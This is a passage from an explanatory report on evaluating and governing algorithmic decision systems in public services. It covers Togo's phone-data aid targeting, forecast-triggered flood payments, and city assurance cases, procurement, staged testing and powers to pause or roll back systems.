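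Flint residents could find out more. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes a public map that drew on the model and gave people easy access to information about their own service lines. A map like this is useful only to people who look it up, so a utility should also write to each household. The letter could read:

"We have not inspected your pipe. Our records and nearby inspections suggest that it is not lead. When we checked 200 randomly chosen homes with a similar prediction, 6 had lead pipes. You can ask us to inspect yours, and until then we will give you a free filter."

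The letter gives a frequency based on inspections and makes clear that nobody has looked at this home's pipe. It also lets a family with a baby, for whom a 3% risk may be too high, ask for an inspection. If 100 of 1,000 households with this risk asked for a hydrovac inspection at $300 each, the utility would spend $30,000, compared with $300,000 to inspect them all.

Such letters might reassure people too much, or frighten those at very low risk, so a utility should test the wording on residents first. It should also keep the prediction in its records after it changes a label to "non-lead". If a crew later finds lead at one of these homes, the utility can identify other homes that the model classified for the same reasons and inspect them too.

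## Charities: allocating aid from satellite images, phone records and flood forecasts

Togo's government used satellite images and phone records to choose who received cash in late 2020 through a programme called Novissi. University researchers and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, helped it choose. The budget covered only the poorest 29% of people in the eligible areas, so people whose predicted income was too high got no money, whereas a household with a low score in Flint waited longer for a crew. Novissi paid about 138,600 people in rural areas. GiveDirectly has also used flood forecasts to decide when to pay people in Mozambique and Nigeria.

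### From phone records to a poverty score

Togo's government launched Novissi in April 2020 for informal workers around the capital, Lomé, who had lost income in the lockdown. Extending it to the rural poor was harder because the country had no register of household incomes, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the two-step method they developed for the government.

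The programme used satellite images to choose which areas were eligible. An existing public dataset contained estimates, based on such images, of the relative wealth of every 2.4 km square in Togo. The researchers averaged these estimates for each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and the programme started in the poorest 100. The estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with household spending in a national survey (1 would be a perfect match), so some poor cantons probably missed out.

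The programme then used phone records to decide who was eligible within those cantons. In September 2020, the national statistics institute surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone. A formula called a proxy means test estimated each person's daily consumption from 12 facts about their household and possessions. The researchers matched these estimates to records of when, where and how often each person called, texted or used mobile data. They trained a model to identify which patterns went with poverty and used it to score every subscriber on Togo's two networks.

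To apply, people dialled a free number and entered their voter ID. They qualified for mobile money payments if they were registered in an eligible canton and their predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. Payments began immediately for some and months later for others. Women got $15.50 a month and men $13 (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*).

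### How many of the poorest each method missed

Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive aid but whom the selection method leaves out. It equals 100% minus recall. Aiken and colleagues simulated several ways of selecting 29% of phone users and calculated how many of the poorest 29% each would miss:

| Method | Feasible in 2020? | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
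| Phone records and machine learning | Yes | 53% | 50% |
| Farm workers first | Yes | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) first | Yes | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | Yes | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | Yes | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | Yes | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household possessions | No | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | No | No data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone model found 47% of the poorest people. Choosing by prefecture would have found 39%, and a lottery 30%. The model was better than the geographic options the government was considering, but still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

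The last two methods would have required a social registry, an up-to-date list of households and their circumstances. Togo had no such registry and no time to build one during the pandemic, so for the emergency it is fair to compare the phone model with the other feasible methods. The comparison with registry-based methods matters more for a permanent programme. Nationally, a proxy means test would have missed 37% of the poorest, compared with 50% for the phone model. The 37% figure is a best case because the researchers developed and evaluated its formula on the same survey.

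According to the paper's summary, the phone method reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with geographic targeting and increased them by 9–35% compared with a registry. These are relative changes, so the 21% is a fall from 67% to 53% in the rural programme and the 4% is a fall from 52% to 50% in the national simulation.

Paying farm workers first deserves more attention than it usually gets. Compared with the phone model, this rule would have missed six more of every 100 of the poorest people in the rural programme and two fewer nationally. There were more farm workers than payments, so the government would also have needed a lottery to choose among them. But applicants would have understood the rule, and could have objected if the voter register listed the wrong occupation for them.

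The ground truth for the rural figures is weak because the phone survey didn't measure consumption. The researchers instead used the proxy means test both to train the model and to judge it. Nationally, that test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. In the national simulation, every method looked more accurate when judged against the test than against consumption, though the phone model's advantage over the other methods changed little. The true rural exclusion error is therefore probably above 53%.

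Both the model and the phone records also need to be recent. When either was about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over geographic targeting.

### Most of the poorest never got a score

The 53% covers only people with an active phone in the eligible cantons. Others dropped out before the model could judge them. The table follows 100 of the poorest registered voters in those cantons, assuming that they dropped out at the same rates as other people until the final step:

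| Step | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Registered to vote in an eligible canton | 100 |
| Tried to apply | 40 |
| Completed the application, which took four attempts on average | 29 |
| Had enough phone history for a score | 21 |
| Approved by the model | 13 |

The last step uses the model's recall of 61% among poor people who managed to apply, which is higher than its recall among all phone users. The result is approximate, but even a perfect model would have reached about 21 of the 100. Persuading 60 people to apply instead of 40 would have added about six recipients, while raising the model's recall from 61% to 80% would have added about four.

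The 60 who never tried include people without a phone and people who hadn't heard of the programme. People without a voter ID, who may have been 2% to 17% of adults, are not in the table. In a national survey in 2018 and 2019, 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. Several people could apply from one phone if each had a SIM card, but someone who bought a card to apply had no call history for the model to score.

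A survey team that visits villages can find some of these people. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in Afghanistan in which adding survey data to phone records improved the selection of poor households. It also warns that digital systems may miss the most marginalised people where few own phones. GiveDirectly says the Togo method is best used to supplement conventional approaches, especially in a crisis.

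### A fairness test among phone owners

Aiken and colleagues tested the model for bias by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They compared the share of each group that the model would select with the share that was truly among the poorest 29%. They also checked whether the model consistently ranked any group as richer or poorer than it was.

Women were no more likely than men to be wrongly ranked as too rich for aid, and the differences between ethnic groups were small. No method treated every group equally, and geographic targeting produced the largest gaps, perhaps because ethnic groups are concentrated in different regions. This is better evidence than the French committee had for its video software, because the researchers measured results for each group.

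But equal shares can hide mistakes, as equal accuracy could in San José. The model might select the right number of women but choose the wrong ones. The check on rankings makes this less likely, but error rates for each group would have been easier to interpret.

A more serious problem is that the test covered only the heads of 4,171 national-survey households that had given a phone number and had recent phone records. Households that gave no number consumed $1.75 per person a day on average, compared with $2.56 for those that did. A programme that requires a phone favours men in rural Togo, even though the model may well treat men and women with phones alike. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) also notes that models trained on Togo's phone data were more accurate in some regions than in others.

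### Consent and "not eligible at this time"

The researchers obtained consent from the people they surveyed before looking at their phone records. But the model also scored millions of other subscribers. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) reports that such projects often analyse phone records without asking the subscribers, because phone companies control the data and local law often does not require consent.

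Asking applicants for permission when they dialled in would have been simple, although people who need money for food are hardly free to refuse. Their consent would also have meant little without an explanation of the data. When Kahn's team phoned 16 villagers to ask about privacy, many struggled to answer because they did not know what the records contained. Some thought phone companies recorded their conversations. The researchers then designed pictures to explain the data.

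They later interviewed 32 people in three villages about privacy. Experts tend to worry about surveillance and the concentration of power, but the villagers talked more about shame, jealousy and their own autonomy. The sample is too small to show how common these concerns are, but a programme could act on them, for example by making sure that neighbours can't find out who received money.

Rejected applicants got a text message saying that they were not eligible at this time. A farmer could not tell from this whether she was rejected because of the canton on her voter registration, a lack of phone history or a score slightly too high. She could correct the canton, but she could not sensibly dispute a score based on hundreds of features of her phone use. Aiken and colleagues describe no way to appeal.

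An appeal could work without explaining the model. A caller could ask the applicant the survey's 12 questions, and the answers could override the score. Some people would exaggerate their poverty, so the programme would have to check a sample in person. The appeals would also provide an independent estimate of how often the model's rejections were wrong.

### Small benefits that phone data could not detect

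Later evidence shows the payments helped. Aiken and colleagues studied 49,083 approved applicants, whom the programme had randomly split into two groups. One group received five monthly payments from the day they registered. The other received the same total from June 2021, and nobody had told them it was coming. A phone survey in May 2021, before the second group's first payment, reached about 9,500 people.

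Food security was 0.06 standard deviations higher among people already paid than among those still waiting, and mental health was 0.07 higher. These effects are small: if the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had been paid had better food security than about 52% of those still waiting, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The payments were also small, at $65 to $78 in total. They had no clear effect on people's finances, work or access to healthcare.

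The trial shows that cash helped the people the model selected. Because everyone in the trial had passed the same test, it does not show whether cash helped them more than it would have helped people chosen another way.

The researchers also tried to detect the programme's benefits from phone records alone and mostly failed. Before the programme, their models explained less than 5% of the variation in people's food security. The phone score therefore reflects long-term poverty much better than current hunger. That is a drawback in an emergency, because a family that lost its income in the lockdown might still have the calling habits of a better-off household.

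### Cash before a flood in Nigeria

In Kogi state, Nigeria, GiveDirectly wanted to pay people before a flood so that they could move children, food and belongings to safety. *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (GiveDirectly, 2025) describes how the charity chose six of 41 wards in May 2024, containing 53 communities, based on past floods, poverty rates and whether the ward was in Nigeria's social registry.

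Staff held meetings in each ward to explain who could apply and that enrolling did not guarantee a payment. Within two weeks, 38,000 people enrolled by phone, of whom 18,000 said they lived in the six wards. Callers asked them questions that a local person could answer, such as the name of a clan leader. Staff then visited the roughly 5,000 people who had passed and another 3,000 they had not reached by phone and, with help from community leaders, confirmed 4,600 as eligible.

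The payment trigger was a forecast that at least 20% of a community's area would flood. Google's AI model forecast the river's behaviour, and JBA Global Resilience, a flood-risk organisation, turned the forecasts into maps of the land that would flood. Residents also reported water levels every day, and GiveDirectly says these reports caught early floods that the software might have missed.

GiveDirectly paid $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, before the flood peaked on 21 October. Another 1,400 did not get their money until 24 October because the charity had paused payments in two wards to check identities. By the charity's own dates, 30% of recipients got their cash after the peak, although its summary says that all 4,600 received it before then.

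All 53 communities flooded, so there were no false alarms among them. But GiveDirectly had picked these wards because they flood often, and predicting a flood everywhere would also have been right 53 times out of 53. To test the forecasts, the charity would need to compare them with what happened in places and years without floods, and count the communities that flooded without a warning.

The share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7% after a second payment of $210. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of that fall was due to the payments, since some families would have recovered anyway as the water receded.

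GiveDirectly updated its account in July 2026 to acknowledge that tens of thousands of people who had enrolled were never paid, and that leaving them without an explanation damaged trust. People without phones could not enrol by themselves. Under the trigger, GiveDirectly also paid everyone verified in a flood zone, including some better-off residents, but not poor people who had already moved to higher ground.

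### False alarms, missed floods and the cost of waiting

A forecast-based payment can turn out in four ways:

| | Severe flood | No severe flood |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Kogi, 2024 | Mozambique, 11 villages |
| Not paid | Mozambique, nearby villages | Turkana, Kenya |

The Mozambique programme had a false alarm and missed floods during the same storm, Cyclone Freddy. GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people, about $940,000 in total, because its forecasts predicted dangerous river levels. Severe floods never reached their villages but hit some nearby villages where nobody had enrolled. Unlike a false gunshot alert, this mistake benefited the people who received the money, 90% of whom had survived a significant flood in the previous year. People in the flooded villages lost out because GiveDirectly had already spent the money.

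*The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) reports that the International Rescue Committee spent six months and about $112,000 in Turkana registering 1,300 households and watching for a drought or flood that never came. That is about $86 per household, with no cash paid out. The trigger for payments may have worked perfectly, so a charity should judge this cost over many seasons.

In Nepal, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) pays only after the national forecasting agency issues an alert. In addition, either the river must have passed an official level, or a three-day forecast must give at least a 70% chance of a flow that occurs about once every two years. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about three in ten forecasts of exactly 70% will be false alarms.

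Adding rainfall data to river data can help catch more floods or reduce false alarms. After Mozambique, GiveDirectly wanted to add triggers because its river forecasts could not predict floods caused by heavy rain. Paying when either signal is high would catch more floods but cause more false alarms. In Bangladesh in April 2026, WFP combined rainfall forecasts with river levels to reduce false alarms. Requiring both signals does that, but it could miss a flood that only one would have predicted.

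Two organisations can also reach different decisions in the same season. In July 2024, WFP's trigger in Bangladesh was met and severe flooding followed. The Bangladesh Red Crescent's first trigger was also met that month, but its second was not, so CHF 248,188 of its CHF 259,432 budget went unspent, according to the international Red Cross federation (IFRC). The two programmes may have covered different districts, so the difference does not prove either trigger was wrong. The Red Crescent then began revising its plan.

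*Fast Action for Floods* (2025) provides the best evidence that early payment is worth these risks. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, some of whom work for WFP, randomly assigned 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh to receive cash either within days of a flood or at least a month later. WFP had registered households in poor, flood-prone districts beforehand, and everyone received a flood warning.

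A few weeks after the flood, the share of households with acceptable diets was 4.2 percentage points higher in the villages paid early, and people there were less depressed and more satisfied with life. Once the other villages had been paid, the two groups were about equally well off, so early payment brought the benefits forward. In Nepal, these benefits appeared even though the money started to arrive two days after the flood peaked, so speed seems to help even when the cash comes too late for an evacuation.

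Christian and colleagues point out that their trial does not measure targeting errors. They studied only households that WFP had chosen in advance, in places where the trigger had been met and a flood had come, so the trial cannot show how much money goes to places that stay dry or how many flooded villages get nothing.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

In Togo, each partner controlled one part of the decision:

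| Partner | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Government | The eligibility rules, the voter register and the use of the model |
| Two phone companies | Call records and mobile money accounts |
| University researchers | The poverty model and its evaluation |
| GiveDirectly | The rural programme, jointly with the digital ministry |

An aid program can fail a poor applicant even when each partner does its part correctly. Suppose a poor woman buys a SIM card to apply, and the system rejects her because the researchers' model cannot score somebody without a call history. The phone company has supplied accurate records, the ministry has applied its rule correctly, and GiveDirectly has paid everyone on the list.

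The government is the natural body to answer her, because it set the rules and, according to *GiveDirectly and Center for Effective Global Action*, used the algorithm to choose recipients after the researchers had built it. According to the *Bridges* judgment, British police could not pass their equality duty to a software supplier, and the same principle would make sense here even though the law is different. The partners' agreement could name one body to handle complaints and require the others to give it the records it needs.

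Outside scrutiny is also difficult because the phone records are too sensitive to publish. The researchers who built the model also evaluated it, though they reported its errors openly. They have released code for analysing such records, so outsiders can examine the method but can't check who should have been paid. An independent auditor would need the phone companies as well as the government to grant access, which would be much easier to arrange before the programme starts.

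In Kogi, the chain ran from Google to JBA to GiveDirectly and then to community leaders, who could effectively exclude people by saying they did not know them. Payments were late because of identity checks, not the forecast, and measuring only the forecast's accuracy would not have revealed this. No government acted as an intermediary between the charity and the applicants. Donors can withdraw their money from GiveDirectly, but a flooded village outside the programme has no such leverage.

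GiveDirectly publishes its mistakes, which is how outsiders know what went wrong in Mozambique. It could also announce before each flood season which communities it has enrolled and what forecast would trigger a payment in each. If a village flooded and received no payment, its residents would then know whether the forecast had missed the flood or the village had never been enrolled.

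## From pilot evidence to an assurance case: requirements and a worked example

A city can give outsiders something to check a pilot against by writing an assurance case, much as a charity does for its aid payments when it publishes the payment triggers before the flood season. Engineers write such cases for railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, where operators have to explain why they believe an installation is safe.

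### Claim, argument, evidence and known weakness

Each point in an assurance case has four elements: a claim, evidence, an argument and a known weakness. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, and the evidence is what somebody measured. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. The known weakness is a reason the claim might still be false.

Suppose London's police claimed that their facial recognition cameras do not lead officers to wrongly stop Black passers-by more often than white ones. Their evidence might be the 2022 test with volunteers, in which the software made no false matches at the strictest threshold. The argument would be that officers have no reason to stop the wrong person if the software makes no false matches. But the test had only 405 participants, and it left out the watchlists, whose outdated entries had caused unjustified stops in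 earlier trials.

Writing out the argument shows that the evidence is about software while the claim is about policing, which a city could easily miss if it published only its claims and test results. Each claim also needs a number or condition that it could fail to meet, because no result could contradict a claim as vague as "the system is fair".

### What cities must do and what is only advice

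| Rule | Is it binding on a city? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, for most "high-risk" systems, from 2 December 2027 | An assessment of effects on people's rights before first use |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Only if the city helps a company test a high-risk system before it goes on sale | A plan for testing in real conditions, with safeguards |
| UK equality duty | Yes, in Britain | Proper consideration of whether a system discriminates |
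| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | No, though central government departments must follow it as a matter of policy | A public record of what a tool does and who is responsible |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | A process for finding, measuring and managing risks |

An annex to the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including remote facial recognition, decisions about essential public benefits, and the dispatch of emergency services. It therefore probably covers gunshot sensors used to dispatch police, but probably not cameras used only to detect potholes.

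Under Article 27, a city must describe who a high-risk system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, lets cities reuse parts of their data protection assessments in this description. It also requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire. These measures will save time, but they don't replace measuring the system's error rates.

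The same law postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. Cooley lists a later deadline, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied only to systems already on the market when the high-risk rules began, so a city buying a new system should plan for 2027.

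Article 60 covers only tests that take place before a product goes on sale, so it would not cover a pilot like Durham's, of a product that many cities were already using. A company can run a pre-sale test with a city as its partner. It normally needs a regulator's approval and the informed consent of the people involved, and the test can last six months, with one possible extension. Cooley does not include this article among the postponed rules, so it seems to apply already.

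By 2 August 2027, each EU country must also have a "regulatory sandbox", in which a regulator supervises tests of new systems. A sandbox could suit a city that wants outside supervision for a system still in development.

The Digital Omnibus also makes it easier to look for unequal errors. A new Article 4a lets organisations that build or use AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains in its preamble that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system as well as from the system's design.

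Under the article's strict conditions, a city cannot use sensitive data if anonymous or synthetic data would work, must delete the data afterwards, and cannot give other parties access to it. The last condition may make it hard to involve an independent evaluator. The article also does not require a city to look for bias.

NIST, the US standards institute, divides its voluntary framework into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A city could use these to organise an assurance case by assigning responsibility, listing who the system affects, testing it and acting on the results. The city would also have to decide who outside the operating organisation can interrupt the system and what evidence should lead them to do so, because neither NIST's framework nor the EU AI Act fully specifies this (Mushkani, 2025, *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*).

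### How small and free purchases escape review

Review rules have no effect on a purchase that the reviewers never hear about. Johnson, Silva and colleagues, in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. For a large purchase, a city typically invites proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract, and in some cities the council then votes on it. Staff can ask about errors and bias at each step, but several kinds of purchase skip some or all of these steps:

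- tools that are free or cost less than a set amount, which staff can buy with a city payment card
- donations, such as the predictive policing software that the company Palantir gave to New Orleans
- "piggyback" purchases, in which a city adopts a contract that another government has already negotiated
- AI features that a vendor adds to a product the city already owns

One procurement director said that price thresholds let cities concentrate on the riskiest projects, with risk judged by cost. Price is a reasonable guide to how much money a city could lose, but a free trial of street cameras can still lead police to stop the wrong person. An IT leader in another city said that central staff had little oversight, or even knowledge, of what departments bought below the threshold. A third city also reviewed donations, because they too came with a contract, so cities can close this gap.

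A full review does not guarantee useful information either. Three interviewees said vendors had refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups. A privacy specialist said her department asked for performance figures but did not know what counted as good. One city wanted to monitor its gunshot detection system, but the vendor provided neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so staff had to "develop their own metrics".

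Staff did better when they had authority to refuse a purchase. One IT director rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", which was not an acceptable answer under city policy. In other cities, reviewers had no say in the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, mostly in larger cities, and did not interview vendors. Their study shows how purchases escape review but not how often. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), by the same research team, advises cities to review every AI purchase, whatever its price. San José and Tempe, Arizona, already require this. To find tools that had escaped review, another city surveyed its staff anonymously so they could answer without fear of punishment.

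### Contract terms that make evaluation possible

Cities often have to sign a contract before they can try the software, as Johnson and colleagues report, and several employees regretted the terms only after problems appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract allowed just five phone calls for support. A city should therefore settle the following terms before a pilot starts:

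| Term | What it should include | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw alerts | The time, place and score of every alert, and of events that the system or its reviewers discarded | Counting errors independently and testing other thresholds |
| Logs | Who saw each alert, what they decided and what happened next | Separating the software's mistakes from people's |
| Model-change notices | Advance warning of updates and new thresholds, with a version number on each alert | Keeping the results of different versions apart |
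| Testing rights | Permission to stage events and publish the results | Measuring how much the system misses |
| Exit rights | An end to the contract without penalty if a claim fails, with the city's data returned and the equipment removed | Acting on a bad result |

Cities tend to overlook model-change notices. Suppose a vendor updates its software halfway through a pilot and precision rises from 50% to 70%. If both versions produce the same number of alerts, the evaluator will report 60%, which is wrong for both versions. The city could ask the vendor not to change the software until the pilot ends, or it could evaluate each version separately.

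Cities don't have to write these terms from scratch. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, has a standard agreement that lets governments monitor and audit a vendor's system. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) offers template clauses on independent audits, logs, updates and the eventual removal of a system. Eslami and colleagues suggest requiring vendors to disclose new AI features and let the city opt out of them. But none of these clauses helps when staff accept a vendor's standard terms online or adopt another city's contract unchanged.

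### Two districts with equal precision

Suppose a city spends a year testing street cameras that detect illegally dumped rubbish. After each alert, an inspector goes to the spot and questions people who live nearby, so a false alert means a needless knock on somebody's door. The cameras cover two districts with 50,000 residents each:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 900 | 300 |
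| Correct alerts | 540 | 180 |
| False alerts | 360 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False alerts per 1,000 residents | 7.2 | 2.4 |

Residents of District A get three times as many needless visits as residents of the other district, even though the vendor could truthfully say that its software is equally precise in both.

These figures also do not show how much dumping the cameras missed. To find out, the evaluator has city staff leave a marked bag of rubbish at each of 60 places in each district, without telling the vendor or the people who monitor the alerts. The cameras detect 48 bags in District A (80%) and 39 in District B (65%). The evaluator excludes these alerts from the table above and makes sure no inspector questions residents about rubbish the city put there.

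If the cameras detect real dumping at the same rates, there were about 675 real incidents in District A and 277 in District B. The cameras would have missed about 135 in District A and 97 in District B. District A has more needless visits and District B gets a less reliable service, but the precision figures don't show either problem.

### How many staged tests are enough

The cameras detected 15 percentage points fewer of the bags in District B, but with only 60 tests in each district some of this gap could be luck. The usual approximate formula for the uncertainty is:

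Standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 60 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.080

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.080

The interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the cameras might work equally well in both districts or much worse in District B.

With 240 tests in each district and the same detection rates, the interval would narrow to between about 7 and 23 points. The city could then be fairly confident that the cameras miss more in District B. Quadrupling the number of tests only halves the width of the interval, so a precise answer can require a very large number of tests. This is manageable for rubbish, because staging a bag costs almost nothing, but a city testing gunshot sensors would find 480 staged shots much harder to arrange.

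The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of the same camera may not be. If a tree blocks a camera's view, for example, that camera will miss nearly every bag. Suppose the evaluator places ten bags in front of each of 24 cameras, and results from the same camera have a correlation of 0.2. The 240 tests would then be worth only about 86 independent ones. It is better to use as many cameras as possible, at different times of day and in different weather, and to allow for any remaining correlation in the analysis.

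### A fairness claim and a stopping rule

Before the pilot, the city expected the cameras to do worse in District B because it has fewer street lights. The city could claim that the cameras' detection rate in District B is less than 10 percentage points below the rate in District A. The 10-point limit is a political judgement about how much worse a service District B's residents should have to accept, so the council, rather than the vendor or the statistician, should choose it.

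The cameras pass only if the whole 95% interval for the gap in detection rates between the districts is below 10 points. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to adopt them. Sixty tests per district are too few, because even if the cameras detected 45 of 60 bags in each, the true gap could still be about 15 points. If the true detection rate were 75% in both districts, the cameras would have about a 72% chance of passing with 240 tests per district and about an 81% chance with 300, so a vendor might reasonably ask for 300.

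The council could then agree the following rule before anyone sees the results:

1. After 60 tests in each district, the city pauses the pilot if the whole interval is above 10 points. The cameras cannot pass at this stage.
2. After 240 tests in each district, the claim passes only if the whole interval is below 10 points.
3. If the claim fails, the vendor may fix the cameras and take one new test. If they fail again, the pilot ends.
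4. If a district reaches 250 false alerts within the year, or 5 per 1,000 residents, inspectors stop questioning residents there. Alerts then go only to the crews who collect rubbish.

In this example, the first 60 tests would not stop the pilot, because the interval starts at −1. If the cameras had detected 54 bags in District A and 33 in District B, the interval would have been about 20 to 50 points and the city would have paused the pilot immediately. After 240 tests, the claim fails because the interval is 7 to 23 points. At a steady rate of alerts, District A would also reach its limit on false alerts in the ninth month.

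The limit of one new test matters because each extra test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Cameras with a true gap of exactly 10 points would pass a single test about 2.5% of the time. If the vendor could take ten tests and keep the best result, the chance would be about 22%.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. Suppose the city has a reviewer check each image before it sends an inspector, and the reviewer discards half of the false alerts but also 5% of the correct ones. False alerts in District A fall to 3.6 per 1,000 residents, which is within the limit. But the share of dumping that leads to a visit also falls, from 80% to 76% in District A and from 65% to 62% in District B. The new test therefore has to include the reviewer as well as the software.

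The city's assurance case at the end of the year might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Known weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of the alerts are correct in each district | Inspectors confirmed 60% in both | Someone may remove rubbish before the inspector arrives | Supported |
| No district has more than 5 false alerts per 1,000 residents | 7.2 in District A, 2.4 in District B | An average can hide one street with constant visits | Failed in District A |
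| Detection in District B is less than 10 points worse | The gap is 15 points, with an interval of 7 to 23 | Staged bags may be easier to spot than real dumping | Failed |
| Crews collect rubbish sooner because of the cameras | None, because the city recorded no collection times in a district without cameras | Not applicable | Unknown |

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results, so that residents know whom to question if nothing is done. The head of the waste department probably wants the cameras to succeed, so the city could give its auditor the power to pause them. The auditor would have two working days to act after the evaluator reports that the pilot has broken a rule. Only the council could restart the cameras, by a public vote.

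### When an assurance case becomes paperwork

A detailed assurance case can also make a bad system look respectable. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise.

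A city could easily repeat this mistake. The department that wants a system would probably write the case, using evidence from the vendor, and both would prefer claims the system can meet. In the rubbish example, a department could have chosen precision as its only measure of fairness and reported a perfect result. Mushkani, who proposes a set of documents for governing city AI, acknowledges that officials could complete them all without really responding to residents.

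A city can reduce this risk by committing to its claims before the pilot and paying a critic of the system to write the list of weaknesses. But a department could still publish a damning assurance case and keep using the system. Recent proposals therefore focus on who can stop a system and for how long.

### Powers to pause, override and roll back

Mushkani proposes a "right to override" for automated traffic signals, electricity grids and building controls, with three levels:

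| Power | Who holds it | Longest duration | When they can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | 4 hours | An immediate risk to safety |
| Municipal pause | A designated city official | 72 hours | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service crosses its threshold |
| Civic board hold | A permanent board that includes community representatives | 30 days | Serious, persistent or systemic effects |

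Any resident could request an override. The system would then switch to a fallback that the city had already tested, such as fixed timings for traffic lights. The city needs a fallback because switching off a useful system can also hurt people. For the rubbish cameras, the city could go back to residents' reports and regular patrols.

The time limits work better for a traffic signal that an engineer can adjust in an afternoon than for a detection system that needs hundreds of new tests. If a hold expires after 30 days and the cameras come back on automatically, the vendor has little reason to hurry. Requiring a council vote to restart the cameras would avoid this.

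Mushkani measures unequal harm by dividing the harm to one group by a baseline, such as the group's demand for electricity, and then dividing the result by the same figure for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means equal harm relative to the baseline, and Mushkani suggests 1.2 as an illustrative threshold for the trigger.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a pilot is paused. In the rubbish pilot, District A's ratio for false alerts is 3 if the baseline is the number of residents, about 1.2 if it is the estimated number of real dumping incidents, and exactly 1 if it is the number of alerts. A department that chooses the baseline after seeing the results could avoid almost any pause.

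Chance can also trigger a pause. Suppose the cameras miss 25% of rubbish in both districts. With 60 tests in each, District B's ratio for missed events would still reach 1.2 more than a quarter of the time. With 240 tests in each, this would happen about one time in eight. A city should therefore set a minimum number of tests as well as a threshold, unless the possible harm is so serious that the city would accept some unnecessary pauses.

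The evidence for the override comes from simulations with invented data. In one, an electricity company had to cut some customers' power during a shortage. Without the override, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 5.61 times as much power as others, relative to their demand. The override reduced this to 0.69 times without changing the total cut, so other customers lost more than twice as much as before. In another simulation, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds.

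These results show that a fallback can be fairer without a large trade-off. But they give little evidence of whether the override would work in a real city. Mushkani designed the electricity fallback to limit the ratio, so a large improvement was almost guaranteed once it switched on. The simulations did not test whether an official would order a pause against a department's wishes, or whether a civic board would agree on one in time. None involved a system that sends people alerts.

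Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a system. Mushkani's 2026 paper includes a template for a memo that records what triggered the rollback, which version the city will restore, what it must do before trying again and how it will tell residents. The memo also lists which earlier outputs need correcting. For example, if a faulty version of a system like Amsterdam's scan cars led the city to fine drivers by mistake, the city would still need to refund them after restoring the old software.

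Some of these powers already exist in other forms, since Essex Police paused its cameras and San Diego's council ended the city's use of plate readers. A binding hold by a civic board, a pause triggered by a fixed ratio and a formal rollback remain untested in a live city sensing system. Mushkani leaves open whether officials would use their powers to pause and roll back.

A city could run an inexpensive drill in the first month of a pilot to partly test whether it can pause the system. The auditor would order a pause without warning, and the evaluator would record how long the alerts took to stop, whether the fallback worked and whether anyone told the residents.
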